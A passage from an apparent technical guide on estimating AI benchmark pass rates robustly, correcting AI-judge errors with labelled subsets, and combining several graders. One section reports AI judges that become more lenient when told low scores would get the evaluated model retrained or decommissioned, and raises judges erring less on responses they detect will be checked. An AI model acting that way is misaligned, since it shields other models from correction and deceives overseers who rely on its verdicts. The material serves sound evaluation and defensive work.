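For a true rate of 60%, 20 runs of 100 tasks and 15% corruption, the formula gives a sampling part of 4.9/√20 = 1.1 points, a corruption part of 4.9 × 0.15 = 0.7 points, and a remainder of 0.2 points. Four times as many runs would halve the sampling part but leave the corruption part unchanged. Runs four times as long would halve both if the share of corrupted runs stayed the same, which it may not if longer runs have more chances to go wrong.

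The remainder matters when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. The scores of uncorrupted runs then barely vary, but a run's score can only move in steps of 1/k, so a corrupted run can add one false pass without looking unusual.

As with single verdicts, Cho and colleagues' estimator reaches this rate without knowing ε, but a valid confidence interval is harder to get. The interval shrinks as the runs get longer, but adding runs helps very little. On clean data, the main term in its width is proportional to 1/√(log R), the same slow rate as for bell-curve measurements. Going from 20 runs to 20,000 reduces this factor only from 0.58 to 0.32. An evaluator who can't limit ε would therefore do better to spend extra budget on longer runs than on more of them.

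They found a worse result for random networks in which some nodes have arbitrary links. Each of these nodes corrupts both a row and a column in the table of which nodes are linked. Estimation is about as accurate as with corrupted rows alone, but if ε is unknown, no valid interval can become short, even as the corruption disappears. A table of results with some bad runs and some bad tasks has a similar structure, although the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

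### Estimators that limit the influence of a run

For pass rates, methods simpler than the batch algorithms come close to the limit. The simplest is to take the median of the run scores. This is the median-of-means method from the previous section with each run as a block, and it works here because most runs are clean.

Suppose a share ε of the runs are corrupted and score above all the uncorrupted ones. The median of all runs is then the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of the uncorrupted runs instead of their median. For ε = 15%, this is the 58.8th percentile, which on a bell curve is 0.22 standard deviations above the centre. The bias is then 1.1 points for 100-task runs, the smallest worst-case bias any method can guarantee. For small ε, the bias is about 1.25 × ε × √(θ(1 − θ)/k), so it follows the ε/√k rule as long as the steps of 1/k between possible scores are small compared with the spread of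 the scores.

The table shows the worst upward bias for a true rate of 60%, ignoring sampling error.

| Corrupted runs | Plain mean, any run length | Median, 100 tasks per run | Median, 1,000 tasks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 15% | 6 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 12 points | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 45% | 18 points | 6.5 points | 2.1 points |

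Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, explain why the median's breakdown point of 50% is the highest possible for any estimator that shifts with the data. Suppose half of the measurements are a copy of the other half, shifted up by a large amount. The data don't show which half is the original, so no estimator can be safe both when the upper half is corrupted and when the lower half is. By the formula in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), the median of 20 runs withstands nine corrupted runs but not ten.

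Since no run can score above 100%, one corrupted run in 20 moves the mean by at most 5 points. But scores from uncorrupted runs vary less as runs get longer, so 5 points can be many times their spread.

The median is about 64% as efficient as the mean, so the median of 20 clean runs is about as precise as the mean of 13. With 20 runs of 100 tasks each, using the median instead of the mean raises the standard error from 1.1 to about 1.4 percentage points.

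The trimmed mean was useless for single verdicts but makes more sense for runs. *Robust estimators*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, notes that it is unbiased for symmetric distributions, and run scores are roughly symmetric unless the true rate is near 0 or 100%. Its breakdown point is the share trimmed from each end. On bell-shaped data, 10% trimming raises the estimate's variance by about 6%, which is an efficiency of 94%. For 20% trimming, the standard large-sample formula gives an efficiency of 87%.

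A Huber-type estimator keeps every run but limits how much each one can affect the estimate. It finds the centre at which the deviations above and below balance, after reducing any deviation larger than a cutoff to the cutoff. Hampel's *Robust Estimation* (1973) gives 1.5 standard deviations as an example of a cutoff, and the usual formula puts the efficiency at that cutoff at 96% on bell-shaped data. Such estimators can reach the maximum breakdown point of 50% but need a separate estimate of the spread, according to *Application of Robust Estimators in Shewhart S-Charts* (2018), a paper on industrial quality control. For pass rates, the binomial formula can supply that estimate.

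These figures are for clean data, which may be the wrong basis for choosing a method. Hampel describes calculations by the statistician John Tukey in which up to 10% of measurements have three times the normal spread but the right centre. At 10%, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, below the median's, while a mean with 6% trimming stays above about 95% over the whole range. So light trimming can make the estimate more precise even when corrupted runs are erratic but don't push the score in one direction.

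The binomial estimator of Ruckstuhl and Welsh uses more of what is known about honest runs. The binomial distribution predicts how often each possible score should occur, so the estimator can check each score's frequency as well as its distance from the centre. Welz (2024), in *Robust Estimation and Inference for Categorical Data*, sets out the definition. For each score z, it compares the observed share of runs, f(z), with the predicted share, p(z), through the residual f(z)/p(z) − 1. Maximum likelihood uses these residuals as they are, while the Ruckstuhl–Welsh estimator caps them at a chosen constant c. In effect, it counts no more runs at any score than 1 + c times the number that the binomial predicts there, and then averages what it has counted. (The predictions depend on the estimate, so a computer has to solve for both together. The estimator can also have a lower cap, which is left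 out here.)

If c is above zero, the estimator is fully efficient on clean data once there are very many runs, because the observed frequencies then match the predicted ones and the cap never applies. However, with c = 0.6, corrupted runs can raise the frequency of a score by up to 60% before the cap applies, so a small corruption spread well across the scores affects the estimator as much as it affects the plain mean. Setting c to zero removes this allowance, but the estimator's errors on clean data then no longer follow a bell curve, which makes confidence intervals harder to compute.

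Welz tested the estimator on 1,000 simulated counts with an average of 4.2, replacing up to 30% of them with zeros. Maximum likelihood was already substantially biased when 10% were replaced, while the capped estimators had almost no bias at 30%. But only about 1.5% of the uncorrupted counts were zero, so the false zeros were easy to spot.

Davies and Gather report that Ruckstuhl and Welsh proved that a breakdown point of 100% is attainable for binomial data. That alone does not make an estimator useful. A rule that always answers "50%" also never breaks down in the formal sense, because no data can push it to 0 or 100%. When corrupted runs imitate the scatter of uncorrupted ones, the practical limit on the breakdown point is still one half.

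### Twenty runs, three of them corrupted

Suppose an evaluator has 20 runs of 100 tasks, and the model's true pass rate is 60%. The 17 uncorrupted runs score 51, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 59, 59, 60, 61, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66 and 69%, which average exactly 60%. The other three runs used a broken grader that passes everything.

The mean of all 20 runs is (17 × 60 + 3 × 100)/20 = 66%. The median is 61%, because the 10th and 11th scores in order are both 61%. The last three columns of the table give the estimates when the corrupted runs report 100%, 70% or 65%. The Huber-type estimator uses a cutoff of 1.5 × 4.9 = 7.35 points, and the Ruckstuhl–Welsh estimator uses c = 0.6.

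| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency on clean data | Three runs at 100% | Three runs at 70% | Three runs at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% | 66.0% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Median | 50% | 64% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 10% | 94% | 63.4% | 61.6% | 60.9% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 20% | 87% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| Huber-type | 50% | 96% | 61.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
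| Ruckstuhl–Welsh | 50% against imitations of honest runs | 100% with very many runs | 60.0% | 60.3% | 60.2% |

The trimmed mean with 10% cut from each end gives a poor estimate here because it removes only two of the three runs at 100%. An evaluator has to choose how much to trim before knowing how many runs are bad, and trimming too little leaves bad runs in the average, where they distort the estimate. The median and the Huber-type estimator don't require that choice.

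The Ruckstuhl–Welsh estimator does best here because it gives almost no weight to the runs that scored 100%, which is practically impossible for a model with a true rate of 60%. But 20 runs are very few for a method that checks the frequency of 101 possible scores. The estimator also gives the honest runs at 51% and 69% only about half weight. The effects of this happen to cancel in this sample, but they might not in another.

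### What a hidden minority can gain

A group that controls three runs and wants to inflate the score would report something like 70% for each, rather than 100%. Each report looks plausible by itself, since about 2.5% of honest runs would score that high. Three reports of 70% raise the mean by only 1.5 points, compared with 6 points for three reports of 100%.

Even this corruption is not well hidden. Three or more of 20 honest runs would score 70% or higher only about 1.3% of the time, and the exact agreement among the three runs is further evidence. The Ruckstuhl–Welsh estimator therefore counts the three together as about a third of one run, and gives 60.3%.

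The group can avoid this by spreading its scores out to 64%, 65% and 66%. The Ruckstuhl–Welsh estimate is then about 60.7%, almost the same as the mean of 60.75%. No method could reliably identify these runs from their scores, but they raise the estimate by less than a percentage point.

Against such a group, the median is no better than the mean. It is 61% whether the corrupted runs score 62% or 100%, because it depends only on how many runs lie on each side of it. Its advantage is that extreme corrupted scores distort it little more than plausible ones do. An evaluator who has already removed the absurd scores can reasonably use the mean of the rest.

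A hidden group of corrupted runs can shift the mean even less when the runs are longer. With 1,000 tasks per run, two standard deviations are only 3.1 points, so three corrupted runs at that distance raise the mean by less than half a point.

### When agreement between runs misleads

All of this requires a majority of the runs to be honest. If 11 of the 20 runs are corrupted and report 70%, the median is 70%, and the nine honest runs look like the outliers. Qiao and Valiant point out that once half of the batches are corrupted, no analysis of the batches can tell the adversary's distribution from the real one. They mention that earlier work gets around this by returning a short list of candidate answers, one of which should be close to the truth, or by using a small amount of verified data to choose among the candidates.

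A fault that affects every run is worse, because the runs still agree with one another. Suppose the test suite passes 10% of incorrect responses in every run. The model with a true rate of 60% then has an observed rate of 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64%. All 20 runs cluster around 64%, and so do their mean, median and trimmed mean. More runs or longer runs only bring these estimates closer to 64%. Qiao and Valiant's theorem allows for such a bias. If the uncorrupted runs' pass rate may differ from the target by up to η, the unavoidable error is at least η + ε/(2√(2k)). Longer runs shrink only the second term.

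When the true rate is very low, the median can be misleading even if no runs are corrupted. If a model gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time, about 61% of uncorrupted 100-task runs contain no harmful answers (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). The median of many runs is therefore 0%, and an evaluator who reported it would conclude that the model never gives harmful answers. The mean, or an estimator built for binomial counts, is a better choice for such low rates.

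### Trimming runs is different from trimming tasks

Repeated runs also provide a pass rate for each task. Trimming tasks with extreme pass rates in case they are faulty changes the quantity being estimated, because θ is the average over all tasks, including the very easy and the very hard. Dropping a few honest runs does not change that quantity, because all honest runs measure the same θ.

In the benchmark described earlier, the model always passes 50 tasks, never passes 30, and passes the other 20 half of the time. Its true pass rate is 60%, and every verdict is correct. Trimming 10% from each end removes ten tasks that it always passes and ten that it never passes, which raises the estimate to (40 + 10)/80 = 62.5%. Trimming 20% from each end gives 66.7%, and trimming 30% gives 75%.

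Hampel warns that robust methods don't apply when the members of a population really do vary widely and the aim is to estimate their average. His example is income, where the average is supposed to include the few very high values. A benchmark's average pass rate is likewise supposed to include its hardest tasks.

Task pass rates also tend to cluster at 0 and 100%, with gaps in between, which can make a trimmed mean erratic. Stigler (1973), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean*, proved that the trimmed mean's errors follow a bell curve in large samples only if the cut-off percentiles are uniquely defined. In the example, exactly 30% of tasks have a pass rate of zero and the next group is at 50%, so a 30% cut falls in the gap between them. If the benchmark were a random sample of such tasks, the cut could land on either side of the gap by chance. Stigler notes that using a trimmed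 mean in such cases can severely bias the conclusions.

Trimming also would not reliably remove the faulty tasks. A test that rejects every correct answer gives a pass rate of zero, and so does a task that is too hard for the model. Someone has to examine the task and the responses to tell the two apart.

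## Derivations of corrections that use a trusted labelled subset

Comparing runs can't reveal a fault that they all share, but checking some of the responses can. Suppose a trusted check, such as a careful expert, determines whether each of L randomly drawn responses truly passes. This labelled subset may be too small to give a precise pass rate by itself, but it shows how often the grader is wrong and in which direction. An evaluator can use that to correct the pass rate calculated from the grader's verdicts on n unchecked responses.

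### Rogan–Gladen: working back from the error rates

The earlier formula for the observed pass rate, q = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity), simplifies to q = θJ + 1 − specificity. Solving for the true rate gives:

θ = (q + specificity − 1)/J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. In their example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity gives an observed rate of 66%. The correction returns the true rate, (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 60%.

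In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity from the L₁ correct responses in the labelled subset and its specificity from the L₀ incorrect ones. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is then:

[q(1 − q)/n + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/L₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/L₀] / J²

The terms in the square brackets come from sampling error in the observed rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Dividing by J multiplies the variance from these errors by 1/J², which roughly doubles it for a judge with a J of 0.7 and multiplies it by 25 when J is 0.2.

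The corrected rate is negative when the judge's pass rate is lower than its estimated false-pass rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### PPI and PPI++: subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, doesn't need the sensitivity or the specificity. Score each verdict +1 if it is a wrongful pass, −1 if it is a wrongful failure and 0 if it is right. The average of these scores over all responses is q − θ, the judge's net error. PPI measures the net error on the labelled subset and subtracts it from the observed rate:

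estimate = q − (q_L − θ_L)

Here q_L is the share of the subset that the judge passed, and θ_L is the share that is correct. The estimate is right on average for any judge and any sample size. Its variance is q(1 − q)/n + [d − (q − θ)²]/L, where d is the share of wrong verdicts. Wrongful passes and wrongful failures can cancel in the net error, but both add to d, so a judge that makes many mistakes gives a noisy correction even if its net error is zero.

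With a bad enough judge, PPI is less precise than ignoring the judge and reporting θ_L. The tuned version, from *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by choosing how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = θ_L + λ(q − q_L)

Setting λ to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the best value as:

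λ* = n/(n + L) × θ(1 − θ)J/(q(1 − q))

The first factor accounts for the sampling error in q. The second is the difference between how often a response is correct when the judge passes it and when the judge fails it.

Rogan–Gladen fits the same formula, with λ = 1/J. Applying its correction to q_L, using error rates estimated from the same subset, gives exactly θ_L. Applying the same correction to q gives θ_L + (q − q_L)/J.

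### One example through all the methods

Take a model with a true pass rate of 60% and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Then J is 0.7 and q is 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%. The judge is wrong on 14% of responses: it fails 6% that are correct and passes 8% that are incorrect. There are 1,000 judged responses and 200 separate labelled ones, of which we expect 120 to be correct. The standard errors are:

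- Rogan–Gladen: √[(0.000236 + 0.000270 + 0.000320)/0.49] = 4.1 points
- PPI: √[0.000236 + (0.14 − 0.02²)/200] = 3.1 points
- PPI++: √[0.24/200 − (1,000/1,200) × 0.168²/(0.2356 × 200)] = 2.6 points
- Labels alone: √(0.24/200) = 3.5 points

(In the PPI++ line, 0.168 is θ(1 − θ)J and 0.2356 is q(1 − q).)

For these inputs, the variance is 0.00120 − 0.00168λ + 0.00141λ², which is lowest at λ = 0.59. The further a method's λ is from 0.59, the larger its standard error. The table also gives the estimates from one possible set of results, in which the judge passes 620 of the 1,000 responses and 128 of the 200 labelled ones. Of those 200, 122 are correct according to the trusted check, and the judge passed 110 of those 122. The last column gives the standard errors for a weaker judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7.

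| Method | λ | Standard error | Estimate from the sample results | Standard error, weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 4.1 points | 58.0% | 9.0 points |
| PPI | 1 | 3.1 points | 59.0% | 4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 2.6 points | 59.8% | 3.2 points |
| Labels alone | 0 | 3.5 points | 61.0% | 3.5 points |

In the sample results, the judge passed 64% of the labelled subset but 62% of the other responses. This suggests that the subset has a slightly higher share of correct responses than the rest, so the 61% pass rate from its trusted labels should be lowered. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that this difference explains the whole 2-point gap, and subtracts 3 points. PPI++ subtracts only 1.2 points because part of the gap may come from chance differences in the judge's error rates between the two groups.

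Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The variance is a parabola in λ, and the best λ is below 1 because it is at most a difference between two probabilities. PPI uses λ = 1 and Rogan–Gladen uses λ = 1/J, which is above 1, so PPI is always closer to the best value.

Even with unlimited judged responses, the standard error of Rogan–Gladen here would fall only to 3.47 points, against 3.46 for the labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan–Gladen does better than the labels alone only if both are above about 85% and the true pass rate is fairly close to 50%.

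An evaluator who could choose how many correct and incorrect responses to label would do slightly better, but verdicts also cost money. Rogan–Gladen would save money in this example only if a verdict cost less than about 1/27,000 as much as a human label, according to a formula that Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*.

### What the more elaborate estimators add

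Maximum likelihood picks the pass rate θ, sensitivity and specificity that make all the data most probable. Unlike Rogan–Gladen, it also uses the direct evidence about θ in the labelled subset. In the example, it amounts to a weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate (42%) and the estimate from the labels alone (58%). Its standard error is 2.6 points, the same as for PPI++.

The efficient-influence-function estimator replaces each verdict with the probability that the response is correct, given that verdict. In the example, 87% of the responses the judge passes are correct, as are 16% of those it fails. The estimator computes these two figures from the labelled subset, averages them over all responses, and then corrects for any average error that remains in the subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that, for pass/fail verdicts, it also matches PPI++ in large samples, and that no standard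 estimator can do better without further assumptions.

Neither the influence-function estimator nor maximum likelihood estimates a pass rate more precisely than PPI++ does. The influence-function estimator is more useful when the judge gives scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, because it can estimate the average trusted label for each rating. PPI++ has only one λ, so it has to treat the relation between ratings and trusted labels as a straight line. Maximum likelihood makes it easy to add outside knowledge. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a version that keeps the judge's error rates within stated bounds.

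These comparisons assume that the labelled subset is reasonably large. PPI++ has to estimate λ from the labels, and with few labels a bad estimate can lose more precision than the judge adds. For normally distributed data, *No Free Lunch* (2025) proved that PPI++ does better than the labels alone only if the judge's scores correlate with the truth at 1/√(L − 2) or more, which is 0.07 for L = 200 labels and 0.28 for L = 15. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labels to report statistics based on a judge.

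### Why a judge may save only half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased estimator of a pass rate can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ when responses are chosen at random for labelling and the judge's verdicts are pass/fail. With unlimited judged responses, PPI++ needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as direct labelling for the same variance, which is the minimum for any such estimator. Here ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In the example, ρ² is 0.24 × 0.49/0.2356 = 0.499, so using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most about half.

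A judge that usually agrees with the truth may still not reduce the number of trusted labels needed. Suppose a model is right on 90% of tasks and the judge passes a random 90% of its responses. The judge is right 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and its false passes and false fails cancel out on average, but its verdicts carry no information about which responses are correct.

By the main theorem, ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. For example, if the model and the judge are both right 90% of the time, the correlation is highest when all of the judge's mistakes are wrongful failures. The judge then fails the 10% of responses that are incorrect and an equal number that are correct, so only half of the responses it fails are actually wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and it approaches 0.5 as both success rates approach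 100%.

This is a problem for evaluating the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. The bound is looser where grading is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could save up to three quarters of the labels. Sampling separately within groups of responses might save somewhat more.

The limit is stricter for Rogan–Gladen. With unlimited judged responses, Lee and colleagues' condition for it to outperform the labels alone is equivalent to ρ² exceeding one half. So where Dorner and colleagues' theorem applies, Rogan–Gladen can't improve on the labels in large samples, however many responses the judge grades.

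### Certifying a low failure rate

A release decision requires a statistical test as well as an estimate. The adjusted threshold from Feng and colleagues, described earlier, assumes the judge's error rates are known. Their full test also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating those rates from labels.

Let D be the share of failures that the judge flags (its specificity) and F the share of proper responses that it flags by mistake (1 − sensitivity). If the highest acceptable failure rate is r, the judge would flag this share of responses from a model exactly at the limit:

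r′ = F + (D − F)r

The evaluator certifies the model if the judge flags a smaller share than the critical value:

c = r′ − 1.645 × √[r′(1 − r′)/n + r² × D(1 − D)/L₀ + (1 − r)² × F(1 − F)/L₁]

The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model at the limit. L₀ is again the number of incorrect responses in the labelled subset, but these now count as the failures. With few labels, the square root is larger and the test is harder to pass.

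The grader in the release example has D = 80% and F = 0. With a 5% limit, 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels that include 10 failures, r′ is again 4% and c is 2.5%. A model would then need a true failure rate below about 3.2% to pass more often than not.

The 5% guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation, which can be inaccurate with only ten labelled failures. A judge that catches 80% of failures will catch all ten about 11% of the time. When it does, the formula treats the judge as perfect and sets c at 3.9%, so a model exactly at the limit has about a 40% chance of certification. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can break down when failures are rare and suggest using exact binomial intervals instead.

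False alarms are an even bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 2% of proper responses. In 10,000 responses, the judge flags 45 of the 50 failures and 199 of the 9,950 proper responses, so more than four fifths of its flags are false alarms. The evaluator can subtract the expected number of false alarms, but has to know the false-alarm rate F very accurately. If F is really 2.5% and the evaluator uses 2%, the estimated failure rate is about 1.1%, more than double the true rate.

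Measuring F that accurately takes many labels. To estimate this model's failure rate with a standard error of 0.1 points, Rogan–Gladen would need about 26,000 labels, even with unlimited judged responses. Using labels without the judge would take about 5,000, and PPI++ would take about 4,200. The judge helps very little here, even though it catches 90% of failures and rarely raises a false alarm.

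Feng and colleagues also derived when their test is more likely than direct labelling to certify a model that meets the limit. With a 5% limit and a true failure rate of 3%, a judge that catches 90% of failures must flag fewer than about 1.7% of proper responses for their test to have this advantage. In their simulations, tests based on PPI usually did better than their own. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their test shows users what kinds of error the judge makes.

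### Why random labelling handles coordinated errors

The variance formulas so far apply to responses drawn at random from a large population. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) sets out another justification for the correction, taken from survey statistics. This approach treats the responses, their true status and the judge's verdicts as fixed, so the only randomness is in which responses get a label.

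Each response then has a fixed error score of +1, 0 or −1. The average score in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average in the whole set. PPI therefore works whether the errors come from independent mistakes, a bias that every judge shares or an attacker who chose which verdicts to falsify.

The attacker in the first section raises the observed rate from 60% to 65% by turning 50 of 1,000 verdicts from failures into passes. If the evaluator labels a random 200 of the 1,000, the sample should contain about ten of the false passes. PPI then subtracts about 5 points from the observed rate, which gives an estimate of about 60% with a standard error of about 1.4 points. More labels reduce the standard error.

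The attack fails because the attacker can't predict the random draw. The Rogan–Gladen correction also still works under this attack, since the random sample shows that the judge now passes 50 of the 400 incorrect responses. The labelled subset would also reveal the 4-point net error of the test suite that was faulty in all 20 runs.

A randomly chosen labelled sample can still miss rare errors. If 0.5% of verdicts are wrong, a sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. The net error is too small to matter for most pass rates, but it could matter for a failure rate near 0.5%.

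### Labels that are not a random sample

People often label the responses that look suspicious or that users have complained about. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of this on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they received from AI models. They sampled responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias did not shrink as the number of labels grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. PPI does not fix this, because it measures the judge's errors on the same skewed sample.

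The size and direction of the bias depend on how the evaluator chose which responses to label and on the correction method. The table uses the judge from the worked example, assumes a true rate of 60%, and ignores sampling error. "Verdict-based" refers to the influence-function approach, which replaces each verdict with the share of correct responses among labelled responses with that verdict.

| How the evaluator chose the labels | PPI | Rogan–Gladen | Verdict-based |
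|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Incorrect responses twice as often as correct ones | 54.9% | 60% | 51.1% |
| Responses the judge failed twice as often as those it passed | 64.9% | 72.0% | 60% |

Oversampling incorrect responses doesn't change the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so the Rogan–Gladen correction still works. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason, despite its higher variance. But oversampling responses that the judge marked as failing distorts the estimates of both sensitivity and specificity, a problem medical statisticians call verification bias. If the evaluator knows each response's chance of selection, weighting each label by the inverse of that chance removes the bias in every case.

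Evaluators can also decide when to stop labelling based on the results. If they keep labelling until a standard confidence interval clears a threshold, it will clear by luck too often. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid under this kind of stopping, even when the judge's verdicts are used to choose which responses people check.

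### Labels that are themselves wrong

All of these methods treat the labels as the truth. If 60% of responses are correct and the labellers wrongly pass 5% of the incorrect ones, every method converges on 62%.

Labellers may also make the same mistakes as the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the judge's verdict on the form they filled in, and acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict. If labellers accept half of the judge's mistakes, they detect only half of its net error, so the correction removes only 2.5 points of the attacker's 5-point inflation. Their agreement with the judge would also make it look more accurate than it is.

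### Error rates borrowed from another model

Reusing a judge's error rates avoids the expense of labelling responses from every new model. PPI's correction is poorly suited to reuse, even if the judge behaves identically towards both models, because it depends on the model's true pass rate. The judge in the worked example has a net error of +2 points for a model with a true rate of 60%, but −7 points for one with a true rate of 90%. Using the first figure to correct the second model's score would give an estimate of 81%.

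The error rates used in the Rogan–Gladen correction can carry over from one model to another only if the judge is equally good at recognising both models' mistakes. Suppose the new model's wrong answers are more convincing, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7. At a true pass rate of 60%, the observed rate is 66%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 65.7%. A rival with a true rate of 63%, for which the old error rates hold, would then appear worse. Fiedler shows that this kind of bias is proportional to 1/J, so the same fall in specificity would cause a bias of 20 points if J were 0.2. More labels from the original model would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

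Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge's J was about 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. This check needs labelled answers from each model, so sharing error rates saves less labelling.

### Graders that behave differently on checked items

We can use the labelled subset to estimate errors in the other verdicts only if the judge treated both sets alike. If a judge makes fewer errors when it can detect that its verdicts will be checked, the subset understates its error rate on the other responses. In the extreme case, the judge makes no errors on the checked responses, and the corrections remove none of its bias on the others.

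In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges the same responses with different statements about the consequences of their verdicts. The judges became more lenient when told that low scores would cause the evaluated model to be retrained or decommissioned. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 points, or 30% in relative terms. The experiment didn't test whether judges behave differently when the context indicates that their verdicts will be checked, but it shows that a sentence in the instructions can change their error rates.

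An evaluator can prevent this by recording all the judge's verdicts before drawing the responses to label, so that the verdicts cannot depend on which responses are drawn. Running the judge again on the labelled subset, with a different prompt or in a separate batch, removes that protection.

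## Proofs about several graders and no trusted labels

Because trusted labels are expensive, many evaluators have several graders judge every response and rely on the agreement between them instead. Under certain assumptions, agreement alone is enough to recover the true pass rate and each grader's error rates. The hardest assumption to check is that the graders err independently.

### Majority voting

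The simplest way to combine graders is to accept the verdict that most of them give. The usual argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) states as follows. If every voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. If each grader is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three graders, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. If graders are worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. When each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right 32% of the time.

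"Independently" here means independently given the truth. Two good graders will agree on most responses because both are usually right. The theorem only requires that when one misjudges a response, the other is no more likely to misjudge it.

A majority vote gives an accurate pass rate only if the graders are better than chance on correct responses and on incorrect ones separately. Suppose each grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%, and the true pass rate is 60%. Each grader is right 73% of the time and reports a pass rate of 81%. But each one passes most incorrect responses, so a majority vote of five independent graders gives 87%, and a very large panel would give 100%. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, make the same point about repeated calls to one judge, where voting moves the judge's accuracy on each kind of response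 further above or below 50%.

A majority vote can overstate the pass rate even when most graders are honest. Suppose three of five graders are honest and make independent errors 10% of the time, while the other two pass everything. An incorrect response then passes if at least one honest grader wrongly passes it, which happens 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). For a model whose true pass rate is 60%, the majority vote gives about 71%.

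### The effective number of graders

When errors are correlated, a panel carries less information than its size suggests. Give each grader's verdict on a response an error score of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these scores have the same variance σ² for every grader, and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. The average score of G graders combines G variances with G(G − 1) covariances of average size ρσ², so its variance is:

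[Gσ² + G(G − 1)ρσ²]/G² = (σ²/G) × [1 + (G − 1)ρ]

With N independent graders, the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of graders:

N = G/(1 + (G − 1)ρ)

As G grows, N approaches 1/ρ. Kohli takes the formula for N from survey statistics and finds an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which limits N to about 2.6.

| Average correlation ρ | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | 100 graders | Ceiling |
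|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula describes how much an average varies. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how often each grader is wrong and which graders err together. Computing ρ requires knowing which verdicts are wrong, and that takes trusted labels or a model used in their place.

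### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote counts all graders equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the truth is unavailable, and applied the method to patient records. For pass/fail verdicts, the unknowns are the true pass rate θ and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The model assumes that errors are independent given the truth.

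If we knew which responses were correct, we could count each grader's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out how likely each response is to be correct. We know neither, so the algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Give each response a weight w, the probability that it is correct. A common start, which *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) also uses, is the majority vote: w is 1 if most graders pass the response and 0 otherwise.
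2. Estimate θ as the average of w. Estimate a grader's sensitivity as the total w of the responses it passed, divided by the total w of all responses. Estimate its specificity in the same way, from 1 − w and the responses it failed.
3. Recompute each w with Bayes' rule. Multiply θ by the probability that a correct response would get exactly these verdicts, multiply 1 − θ by the probability that an incorrect one would, and divide the first product by the sum of both.
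4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

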